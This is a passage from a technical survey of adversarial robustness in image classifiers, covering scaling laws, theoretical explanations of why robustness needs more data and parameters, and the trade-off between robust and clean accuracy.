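| Jordan, slowest | 96.05 | not tested | $7.2\times10^{15}$ |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 79 million parameters | 93.11 | 71.59 | $2.1\times10^{20}$ |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 366 million parameters | 93.68 | 73.71 | $1.4\times10^{21}$ |

The last network took about four million times as much computation as the fastest of Jordan's. It has 186 times as many parameters, processed about 1,000 times as many images, and used about 21 times as many operations per parameter per image. The attack accounts for a factor of nine in that 21, and the network's design accounts for the rest.

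Much of the progress in clean accuracy came from better methods rather than more computation. In 2011 the best CIFAR-10 network reached 80.5%, and according to Jordan, training it took 26 times as many FLOPs as training with his program, which reaches 94%.

Each further point of clean accuracy multiplies the computation by more than a point of robust accuracy does. Going from 94% to 95% clean accuracy takes about four times the computation, and going from 95% to 96% multiplies it by another five, compared with 2.5 per point for robust accuracy. The comparison reverses when gains are measured by the share of errors removed. Across Jordan's three programs, ten times the computation removes about 27% of the remaining clean errors, while between the two robust networks it removes only about 9% of the errors under attack.

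The factor of four million also compares a clean result that took little compute with the robust record. The clean record is 99.50%, and extending the trend of Jordan's programs to that level gives about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, more than the robust record took. The trend covers only errors between 4% and 6%, so this estimate is rough, but the last few points of clean accuracy clearly take a lot of compute too.

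### How far can the laws be extrapolated?

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to runs of up to about $2.5\times10^{20}$ FLOPs and confirmed them at $1.4\times10^{21}$. The estimate for matching human performance is almost nine orders of magnitude higher, and it depends on assumptions that the experiments could not test.

The predicted accuracy depends on the shape of the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three versions and judged that they led to similar conclusions. That is true for planning a run of $10^{21}$ FLOPs, but for $10^{25}$ FLOPs and images with an FID of 1.76, the predicted losses are 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which convert to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The most optimistic version is a plain power law with no ceiling, because it lacks the constant term that produces the ceiling near 90% in the other two.

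The line that converts loss to accuracy has a similar problem. It fits the observed runs very well, but those runs had losses of about 0.7 or higher, and the ceiling comes from applying the line at a loss of 0.48.

The laws are also based on one family of networks and one dataset, and Bartoldson and colleagues called for tests on others, such as vision transformers on ImageNet. In 2025, Wu and colleagues did part of this by training vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Their smaller network, ViT-B/2, reached 71.31% robust accuracy after training on the same number of images as the WideResNet that reached 70.69%, and it used 44% less computation per image. The robust accuracy reached with a given amount of computation therefore depends on the design of the network.

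The slope agrees better with the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues. Tripling the length of training raised the ViT-B/2's robust accuracy by 1.21 points, and switching to the larger ViT-L/2 raised it by 0.86. Combining the larger network with five times the training raised it by 3.66 points, to 74.97%. Judging by the training speeds that Wu and colleagues report, this last run took about 16 times the computation of the first. The formula gives a gain of 3.7 points for a WideResNet with the same increase. The estimate of computation is rough, so the closeness of the match is probably partly chance, but it suggests that the law holds for another design over this range.

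Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured certified accuracy, a proven lower bound on robust accuracy, under an l-2 limit of 36/255. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, with more passes over the smaller ones so that every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the number of images raised certified accuracy by about 5 points. Extra computation on the same images helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. Convolutional networks and simpler fully connected ones were about equally robust after long training, so the need for data does not seem specific to WideResNets.

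None of these results tests the ceiling. The 74.97% reported by Wu and colleagues is still almost nine points below the 83.7% maximum that the formula predicts with today's synthetic images. According to the formula, reaching 80% would take several thousand times the computation used for the 73.71% network, so a direct test is unlikely unless someone finds a way to train with much less computation.

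## Why is robustness harder to learn than ordinary accuracy?

Researchers have three main explanations for why robust accuracy takes so many more images and so much larger networks than clean accuracy. They argue that robust classification needs more examples even in very simple problems, that ordinary training teaches networks patterns that tiny changes to an image can reverse, and that fitting data smoothly takes far more parameters than merely fitting it. These explanations are compatible, but the need for data has the most support in CIFAR-10 results, while the theorem about network size does not strictly apply to the networks that now lead on that benchmark.

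### More examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how many examples a learner needs with and without an attacker. They chose a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. A fair coin picks a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and each input is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

Here $\theta$ is a fixed vector of $d$ numbers that the learner doesn't know, $g$ is Gaussian noise, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The length of $\theta$ is $\sqrt{d}$, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise can be much larger than that, up to a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. A classifier can't reliably predict the label from any single entry of the input, but it can by combining all of them.

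A learner with one example can multiply it by its label to get a rough estimate $w$ of $\theta$. It then labels a new input $x$ by the sign of the score $w\cdot x$, the sum of the input's values weighted by the entries of $w$. Suppose $d$ is 10,000, every entry of $\theta$ is +1 or −1, and $\sigma$ is 5. For new inputs labelled +1, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is almost never negative. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy however large $d$ is.

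An attacker who can change every value by up to 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, by the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues. Because $w$ comes from one noisy example, its entries average about 4 in absolute value, so the attack lowers the score by about 10,200. This exceeds the signal of 10,000, and the classifier does no better than guessing. Averaging four examples halves the noise in $w$ and shrinks the average size of its entries to about 2.2. The attack then removes about 5,400 of the 10,000, and the classifier is rarely wrong.

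With a million values per input and $\sigma$ at 15.8, one example still gives excellent clean accuracy, but the learner needs about 40 to bring the entries of $w$ down to 2.2. In general, the number of examples that is enough for robust classification grows as

$$n \approx \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any classifier mislabels almost half of the attacked inputs. The attacker computes the best estimate of $\theta$ that the training examples allow and subtracts it from inputs of one class and adds it to inputs of the other. When examples are few, this estimate is small enough to fit within the limit, and afterwards the two classes look the same to anyone who knows only the training examples.

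Their experiments showed a similar shortage in practice. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but labelled only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so it had trouble generalising mainly under attack. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with significantly fewer images than robust accuracy.

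If this explanation is right, robust accuracy should rise with more data, and it has. Additional images account for roughly 11 to 14 of the 29.67 points gained on CIFAR-10 since 2018. Prach and Lampert's certified networks also support the explanation, since they gained more from extra images than from extra computation.

The synthetic images, however, count against a strict version of the argument. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard network robustly. Their lower bound applies to every procedure that starts from the same examples, including training an image generator on them and then a classifier on its output. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues did this in 2021 and reached 66.10% robust accuracy. The original 50,000 images therefore contained enough information for that score, but earlier training methods had failed to extract it.

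How many more examples robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second problem in which every input value is exactly +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, but one example is enough if the classifier first rounds each value to the nearer of +1 and −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1. A similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

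The Gaussian problem also doesn't predict the slow gains or the benefit of larger networks. Its robust error falls from near 50% to 1% over a fairly narrow range of $n$, and a linear classifier is enough to solve it.

### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are easy to fool because they have learned something true about the data. They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For a problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

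$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\, f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the most harmful permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change to the image. For example, a faint texture might make certain pixels 2 steps brighter in photographs of trucks and 2 steps darker in photographs of cars. It would help a classifier, but an attacker who may change every pixel by up to 8 steps could easily reverse it. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so it would not discourage a network from using this one.

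To test whether such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image with that label. To a person, the new training set looks almost entirely mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered test images with correct labels.

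| Training set | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every cat in the training set is labeled "deer", a network that relies on the visible cat will call cats in the test set deer and score below the 10% expected from guessing. A score of 43.7% means that the network learned from the tiny changes, and that what it learned also identifies real deer.

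"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes a training set built to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good robust accuracy. When the set was built from an ordinary network's features instead, the same training produced good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. The training data therefore affects how easy a network is to fool, even when the training method stays the same.

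### Replies to the relabelling experiment

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, showed that the random-label result is partly an artefact. Changing an image towards a random class can add a faint trace of a robust feature. A linear model that used only robust features and was trained on the random-label set reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. When trained on the set with fixed wrong labels, the same model scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, so this leakage does not explain the 43.7%.

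Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the altered pixels mattered. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong. He then trained a new network on only those images, unaltered but with the first network's wrong labels, and it reached 49.7%. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that this information is the features the first network had learned. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will call a horse on grass a frog, and the next network will learn the association from that label.

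The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He designed an attack that fools one network while ten others, trained on the same task from different starting points, still favour the correct label. With a CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, it fooled its target as often as PGD did, but the images it made taught a new network almost nothing:

| Result | PGD (%) | Nakkiran's attack (%) |
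|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it targets | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1 | 0.8 |
| Clean accuracy of a network trained on the relabelled images | 23.7 | 2.5 |

Some adversarial examples exploit quirks of one network rather than general patterns in the data. Nakkiran built a dataset without any fragile patterns. Its images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier resists pixel changes of up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. A standard network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

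Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They had claimed only that useful fragile patterns exist, so removing the quirks of individual networks would not end the problem. Nakkiran also objected that their formal definition is too loose, because every possible dataset has non-robust features under it. Goh raised a related problem in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), which is that adding a useless fragile pattern to a useful robust one produces a feature that meets the definition. Goh's objection does not apply to the fixed-label experiment, because a network trained on such mixtures would have learned the robust part with the wrong label and failed on the test images.

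Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the fragile patterns are much less useful to networks trained without labels than to those trained with them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use fragile patterns from "adversarial bugs", which come from blind spots in one network's parameters. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the original finding to medical images, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which fragile patterns mislead ordinary networks while robust networks do better.

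### A rival explanation inside the network

Two recent papers attribute the difficulty of learning robustness to how networks store information. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents many more features than it has internal values by letting the features overlap slightly. This usually does little harm because few features are active in any one image, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 200 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the target rises by 1.0 although nothing in the image resembles it.

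*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents superposition as the main source of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes a weaker claim. Its experiments on toy models and vision transformers show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. Superposition alone does not easily explain why ordinary training on the robust-feature dataset of Ilyas and colleagues produced robust networks, unless that dataset changed how the features overlapped.

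### Does the record fit?

If ordinary training rewards fragile patterns, better ordinary training should not make networks robust. Consistent with this, Carmon and colleagues' ordinary network had a robust accuracy of zero even when trained on 500,000 extra photographs. The explanation also implies that adversarial training should lower clean accuracy, because it removes useful patterns. But it does not account for why robust accuracy should rise slowly or need hundreds of millions of images and larger networks.

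Robust networks can use only the patterns that survive an attack, so they might be expected to resemble one another. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) found mixed evidence for this in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. They rebuilt images to contain only the features that one network uses, and other networks' predictions on them agreed more as robustness rose. On ordinary images, predictions agreed less as robustness rose. Robust networks seem to use similar patterns but combine them differently.

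### Larger networks

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function needs many more parameters to fit data smoothly than to fit it at all. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit of change in its input, using l-2 length. If it is small, no small change to an image can move the output far. For $n$ training examples with $d$ values each and a function with $p$ parameters, they showed that, apart from logarithmic factors,

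$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the error that even a perfect predictor would make because the labels are partly random, and $\epsilon$ is how far the function's training error falls below that level. Neither symbol has the meaning it had in the Gaussian problem. It takes about $n$ parameters to fit $n$ examples and about $nd$ to fit them smoothly. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, $nd$ is about 154 million. The square root in the formula is about 55 for a network with 50,000 parameters, 10 for one with 1.5 million, and 1 for one with 154 million.

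The theorem has three assumptions:

- The function's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and no parameter is enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most of them. (A mixture of several such groups of inputs is also allowed.)
- The labels contain some noise.

The proof combines the last two. A smooth function is almost constant over most inputs, so if its Lipschitz constant is $L$, it matches $n$ random labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family of functions with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Rearranging this gives the formula.

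Bubeck and Sellke compared the theorem with older experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 images of 784 pixels. They guessed that the effective $d$ was between 15 and 150, because an image's pixels do not all vary freely. With that range, the theorem predicts a need for 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke called the comparison highly speculative. They also estimated that good robust ImageNet networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest then had under a billion. AdvXL reached 71.0% robust accuracy with about one billion, so the forecast is still untested.

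The theorem fits some of the experimental results. Larger networks are more robust, and in the 2020 experiments by Gowal and colleagues they benefited more from extra photographs. In the fits by Bartoldson and colleagues, the best network size grows almost in proportion to the number of images, consistent with $p\approx nd$. But the best size for language models grows in nearly the same way with their training data, without any attacker, so this growth is weak evidence for the theorem.

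A bigger problem is that the theorem applies only to functions whose training error is below the level of noise in the labels, which probably excludes the record networks. The 73.71% network trained on 300 million different synthetic images, so $nd$ was about 900 billion, or 2,500 times its number of parameters. It saw each image fewer than twice on average, so it had little chance to memorise them. Bubeck and Sellke pointed out that the law doesn't apply if training stops before a network fits the noise, citing early-stopping results from Rice and colleagues. Their theorem also concerns the l-2 rule and training error, whereas the main record uses the l-infinity rule and test images.

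A large network is not enough on its own either. Bubeck and Sellke showed that about $nd$ parameters suffice to build a smooth function that fits every training example by placing a small bump at each one. This function is zero everywhere else, so it would be useless on new images.

### Recent work on the size theorem

A classifier's labels change abruptly, so they have no meaningful Lipschitz constant, and rescaling its output scores changes their Lipschitz constant without changing any label. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore measured smoothness as the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. They proved, under similar assumptions, that a classifier with about $n$ parameters that fits noisy training data must have a small average distance, and that a large average distance requires about $nd$ parameters. In their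 tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance increased with both network width and test accuracy. This supports the link between size and robustness, although the average distance can be large even when many images lie very close to a boundary.

The constants in these theorems make them poor guides to actual network sizes. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) calculates the constants for a version of Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, and they include a factor of 1/512. For a network with 36 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10's own images, even generous values for everything else give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of about 0.004, which is too low to rule out anything of interest.

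*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry condition, but its bound for arbitrary data is weaker, growing only as $n^{1/d}$. With $n$ = 50,000 images of $d$ = 3,072 values each, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004, so the amount of data hardly affects the bound.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust accuracy on new images. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connected the two for functions that fit noisy labels. If $\hat{R}$ is the error on unaltered training images, $L$ the Lipschitz constant and $\rho$ the l-2 perturbation limit, they showed that

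$$\text{robust test error} - \text{robust training error} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{\hat{R}} + L\rho\right)^2$$

If the noise level $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, the training error is 0.01 and $L\rho$ is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21, so nearly all of the robust error does not appear during training. In this setting, a smooth function that memorises noisy labels looks robust on its training images but fails on new ones, which resembles the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues observed.

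## Must a robust classifier be less accurate on ordinary images?

Nobody has shown that a robust image classifier must be less accurate on ordinary images, but all the robust networks built so far are less accurate than the best ordinary ones. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they are on average about 8 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. Theorists have proved that such a loss is unavoidable for some kinds of data and avoidable for others, but it is not settled which kind photographs are.

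### Problems in which the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one reliable value, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and $d$ weak values, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

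Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. A single weak value has the same sign as the label about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label's 99.9% of the time. A classifier has to use the weak values to exceed 95% clean accuracy.

Suppose an attacker can change every value by up to 0.06. That is far too little to flip the reliable value, which is +1 or −1, but it can move the average of the weak values from 0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that relies on the weak values is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the reliable value is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

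Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer combination escapes this. If a classifier's clean accuracy is $1-\delta$ and the reliable value is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p$ at 0.95, the factor is 19:

| Clean accuracy (%) | Highest possible robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 95 | 95 |
| 96 | 76 |
| 97 | 57 |
| 99 | 19 |

The factor of 19 comes from inputs that no classifier can tell apart. After the attack, most inputs with the label +1 have a reliable value of +1 and weak values that look like those of the other class. An unattacked input with the label −1 looks the same when its reliable value is wrong, so the classifier must give both the same answer. Inputs whose reliable and weak values disagree make up 5% of ordinary inputs but 95% of attacked ones, so each point of clean accuracy gained by following the weak values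 lowers robust accuracy by 19 points.

The conflict between robust and clean accuracy comes from the distribution the data are drawn from, so more training data would not remove it. This result is therefore stronger than that of Schmidt and colleagues, in which enough examples produce a robust classifier.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues, who split robust error into natural and boundary error, gave a simpler example. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates across stripes as wide as the perturbation limit, so a limit of 0.1 gives ten stripes. A classifier that has learned the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, the lowest possible.

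Early measurements on real images seemed to fit the idea of a tradeoff. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that smaller changes to an image could fool the more accurate ones. Its fitted formula for the l-infinity rule implies that the change needed shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

### The case that photographs are different

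Both invented problems have classes that lie within the attacker's reach of each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is true of real images. For each image they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance by the l-infinity rule. In steps on the 0 to 255 scale, the smallest distances were:

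| Dataset | Usual perturbation limit | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

On CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 on the 0-to-255 scale in at least one colour value, while the attacker can change each value by at most 8. The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images.

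If whole classes are this far apart, and not just the sampled images, a perfect robust classifier exists. Yang and colleagues described one that measures the distance from the input to every class and picks the nearest. Suppose the classes are at least 54 steps apart. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class, and the attack moves it at most 8 steps away. It is then still at least 46 steps from every other class, so the answer does not change. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between the two accuracies is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

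### How both results can be true

The two theorems are compatible because they start from different assumptions. In the problem from Tsipras and colleagues, the bell curves have no edges, so the classes overlap and the recipe fails. Yang and colleagues add that the bound holds only when the attacker's limit is at least twice $\eta$, and they argue that real attacks are much weaker relative to the distance between classes.

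These measurements may not settle the matter for photographs, because a large sample from the problem that Tsipras and colleagues invented would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak values, two inputs nearly always differ a great deal in at least one of them. Among 60,000 inputs, the closest two with different labels would still be more than 4 apart, about 70 times the attacker's limit of 0.06. Yet no classifier for that problem can be both very accurate and robust on new inputs, so distances between sampled images cannot show that the classes are separate. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem applies to whole classes and that they measured only samples, but they expected high accuracy and robustness to be possible at least on the test sets.

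Their training experiments are more informative about where the loss comes from today. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was both accurate and robust on its training images, but much less so on test images. It correctly labelled 99.84% of unaltered training images and 83.51% of unaltered test images, compared with 100% and 93.81% for the ordinary network. Under a ten-step PGD attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.51% on test images.

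Better generalisation should then raise both accuracies, and in these experiments it often did. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, the best TRADES network gained 0.23 points of clean accuracy and 3.74 points under attack.

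The same pattern holds over a longer period for the leading CIFAR-10 networks, whose natural error and boundary error both fell by about half between 2018 and 2024. The extra photographs Carmon and colleagues used in 2019 also raised both clean and robust accuracy. If photographs impose a limit of the kind Tsipras and colleagues described, these networks had not reached it.

For a fixed network and training set, though, the trade-off is real, and its size depends on the dataset. When Zhang, Xing and colleagues raised the weight on robustness in the TRADES loss from 0.1 to 5, clean accuracy fell by 9.6 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.25 points on MNIST. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), showing unaltered images more often during training raised a WideResNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered its accuracy under perturbations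 of up to 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. On a smaller network, the same change raised both. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as "hard to handle".

Theorists have also begun to measure the loss instead of asking whether there is one. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied two-class problems and classifiers that can have any decision boundary. They proved that the distance between the boundaries of the most robust classifier and the best ordinary classifier grows at most in proportion to the perturbation limit $\epsilon$ when the ordinary boundary is regular enough, and to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ otherwise. Halving $\epsilon$ would therefore halve the bound in the first case and cut it by about 29% in the second. The bound does not determine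 how many more images the robust classifier gets wrong, which depends on how many lie near the boundary.

### What robust networks lose in practice

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without giving the score an ordinary network would have reached. Bunzel built VanillaBench to supply that comparison for all 186 defended networks on four RobustBench tracks in July 2026.

He compared each network's clean accuracy with several reference figures. Three came from the Papers with Code rankings: the best ordinary accuracy, the median, and the median of the top ten. A fourth was the best accuracy published by the year in which the robust network appeared. The last was the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture, which he looked up by hand in public code collections and in the papers that introduced each design. The average losses, in percentage points, were:

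| Track | Networks | Average clean accuracy (%) | Loss against the best | Loss against the median | Loss against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 98 | 87.49 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 | 20 | 91.79 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 38 | 66.61 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 30 | 73.12 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 |

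Comparing robust and ordinary networks of the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of robustness on clean accuracy, since the best ordinary networks are often newer or larger. The accuracy gap between networks of the same architecture is about two-thirds of the gap between the robust network and the best ordinary network on CIFAR-10, and a little under half of it on ImageNet.

The most robust networks lose less clean accuracy than the average robust network. The ten highest-ranked on the CIFAR-10 l-infinity track average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the record, and the ten highest-ranked on ImageNet average 13.06 points below the record for that dataset. Across the leaderboard, high robust accuracy tends to go with high clean accuracy, because more data and better training raise both.

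The loss has also narrowed with time, though not steadily. These figures compare the average clean accuracy of each year's robust networks with the best ordinary accuracy published by then:

| Year | Loss on CIFAR-10, l-infinity (points) | Loss on ImageNet (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12.38 | 24.98 |
| 2020 | 14.94 | 29.95 |
| 2021 | 11.11 | no networks |
| 2022 | 12.00 | 18.36 |
| 2023 | 6.34 | 15.12 |
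| 2024 | 8.08 | 13.65 |

The CIFAR-10 figure for 2023 averages only four networks, so the apparent setback in 2024 means little.

The architecture figures are not precise to the two decimal places given. Bunzel matched 184 networks, but he matched 94 of them to a related design because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact one. The substitutes can be poor. For WideResNet-70-16, the design of several record networks, he used the 95.34% of a much smaller WideResNet, although another WideResNet smaller than the 70-16 has 96.0%. Using only exact matches changes the CIFAR-10 l-infinity loss slightly, to 7.92 points, and the CIFAR-100 loss a lot, to 13.96. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, but their accuracies come from older training recipes, so the loss looks smaller than it would against a well-trained modern version.

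Extra training data also complicates the comparison, since many robust networks had it and ordinary networks of the same design usually did not. Carmon and colleagues avoided this by training both kinds on the same 550,000 images. Their robust network was 6.7 points less accurate than the ordinary one, which is close to VanillaBench's average. The rankings behind the other reference figures are short, curated lists. The paper's figure captions contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%. The numbers here come from the tables.

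### Combining a robust and an ordinary network

If ordinary networks are better on unaltered images and robust ones on attacked images, a classifier might use both, but images do not come labelled as unaltered or attacked. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relied on a difference in confidence. Robust networks tend to be much more confident when right than when wrong, even under attack, while ordinary networks are often extremely confident in the wrong answers that an attacker causes.

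MixedNUTS adds up the two networks' outputs for each class $i$:

$$(1-\alpha)\, g_i(x) + \alpha\, h_i(x)$$

Here $h_i$ is the probability the robust network assigns to class $i$, and $g_i$ is 1 for the ordinary network's top class and 0 for all others, so the ordinary network adds the same amount to its top class however confident it is. The weight $\alpha$ is close to 1. On CIFAR-100 it is 0.986, so the ordinary network can change the robust network's prediction only if the robust network's top two probabilities are within about 0.014 of each other.

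With the robust network's raw probabilities, such a small vote would rarely change the result. MixedNUTS therefore transforms the robust network's scores with a formula that has three adjustable numbers. The formula pushes low scores towards zero and raises the rest to a power, so that large leads grow and small ones shrink. The ordinary network can then correct many of the robust network's uncertain mistakes on unaltered images. On attacked images the ordinary network is almost always wrong, but its vote is too small to overturn most of the robust network's correct answers.

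Neither network needs further training. Once an attack has supplied confidence figures for about 1,000 images, a laptop can find the best settings in under ten seconds. Bai and colleagues reported these results, with robust accuracy measured by a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture:

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 98.50 | 0.00 |
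| | Robust | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| | MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 69.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 91.38 | 0.00 |
| | Robust | 75.22 | 42.67 |
| | MixedNUTS | 83.08 | 41.80 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 86.18 | 0.00 |
| | Robust | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| | MixedNUTS | 81.48 | 58.50 |

The mixture recovers about half of the clean accuracy gap between its two networks on CIFAR-100 and a little over a third on the other datasets, but loses about one point of robust accuracy. An earlier mixture of the same two CIFAR-100 networks gained more clean accuracy (9.99 points), but it lost 3.95 points of robust accuracy and needed a third network.

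Reducing the ordinary network's output to a single vote masks its gradients, so Bai and colleagues gave the attack a smooth substitute for the vote and let it partly bypass the transformation. The bypass lowered the CIFAR-100 score from 42.97% to 41.80%, and the number of images that only Square Attack could break fell from 12 to zero. The design also gives some reason to trust the result, because the mixture always keeps a correct answer when the robust network's lead under attack is still larger than the vote.

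Running two networks instead of the robust one alone increases the computation per image by 25% on CIFAR-10, 39% on CIFAR-100 and about 100% on ImageNet.

### Why the cost matters for deployment

Bai and colleagues write that companies rarely deploy robust models, partly because the loss of clean accuracy puts off users and the businesses that depend on them. Most images that a deployed system receives are ordinary. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which mostly encounters normal street signs and rarely an adversarial one, so its designer may give up robustness for higher clean accuracy.

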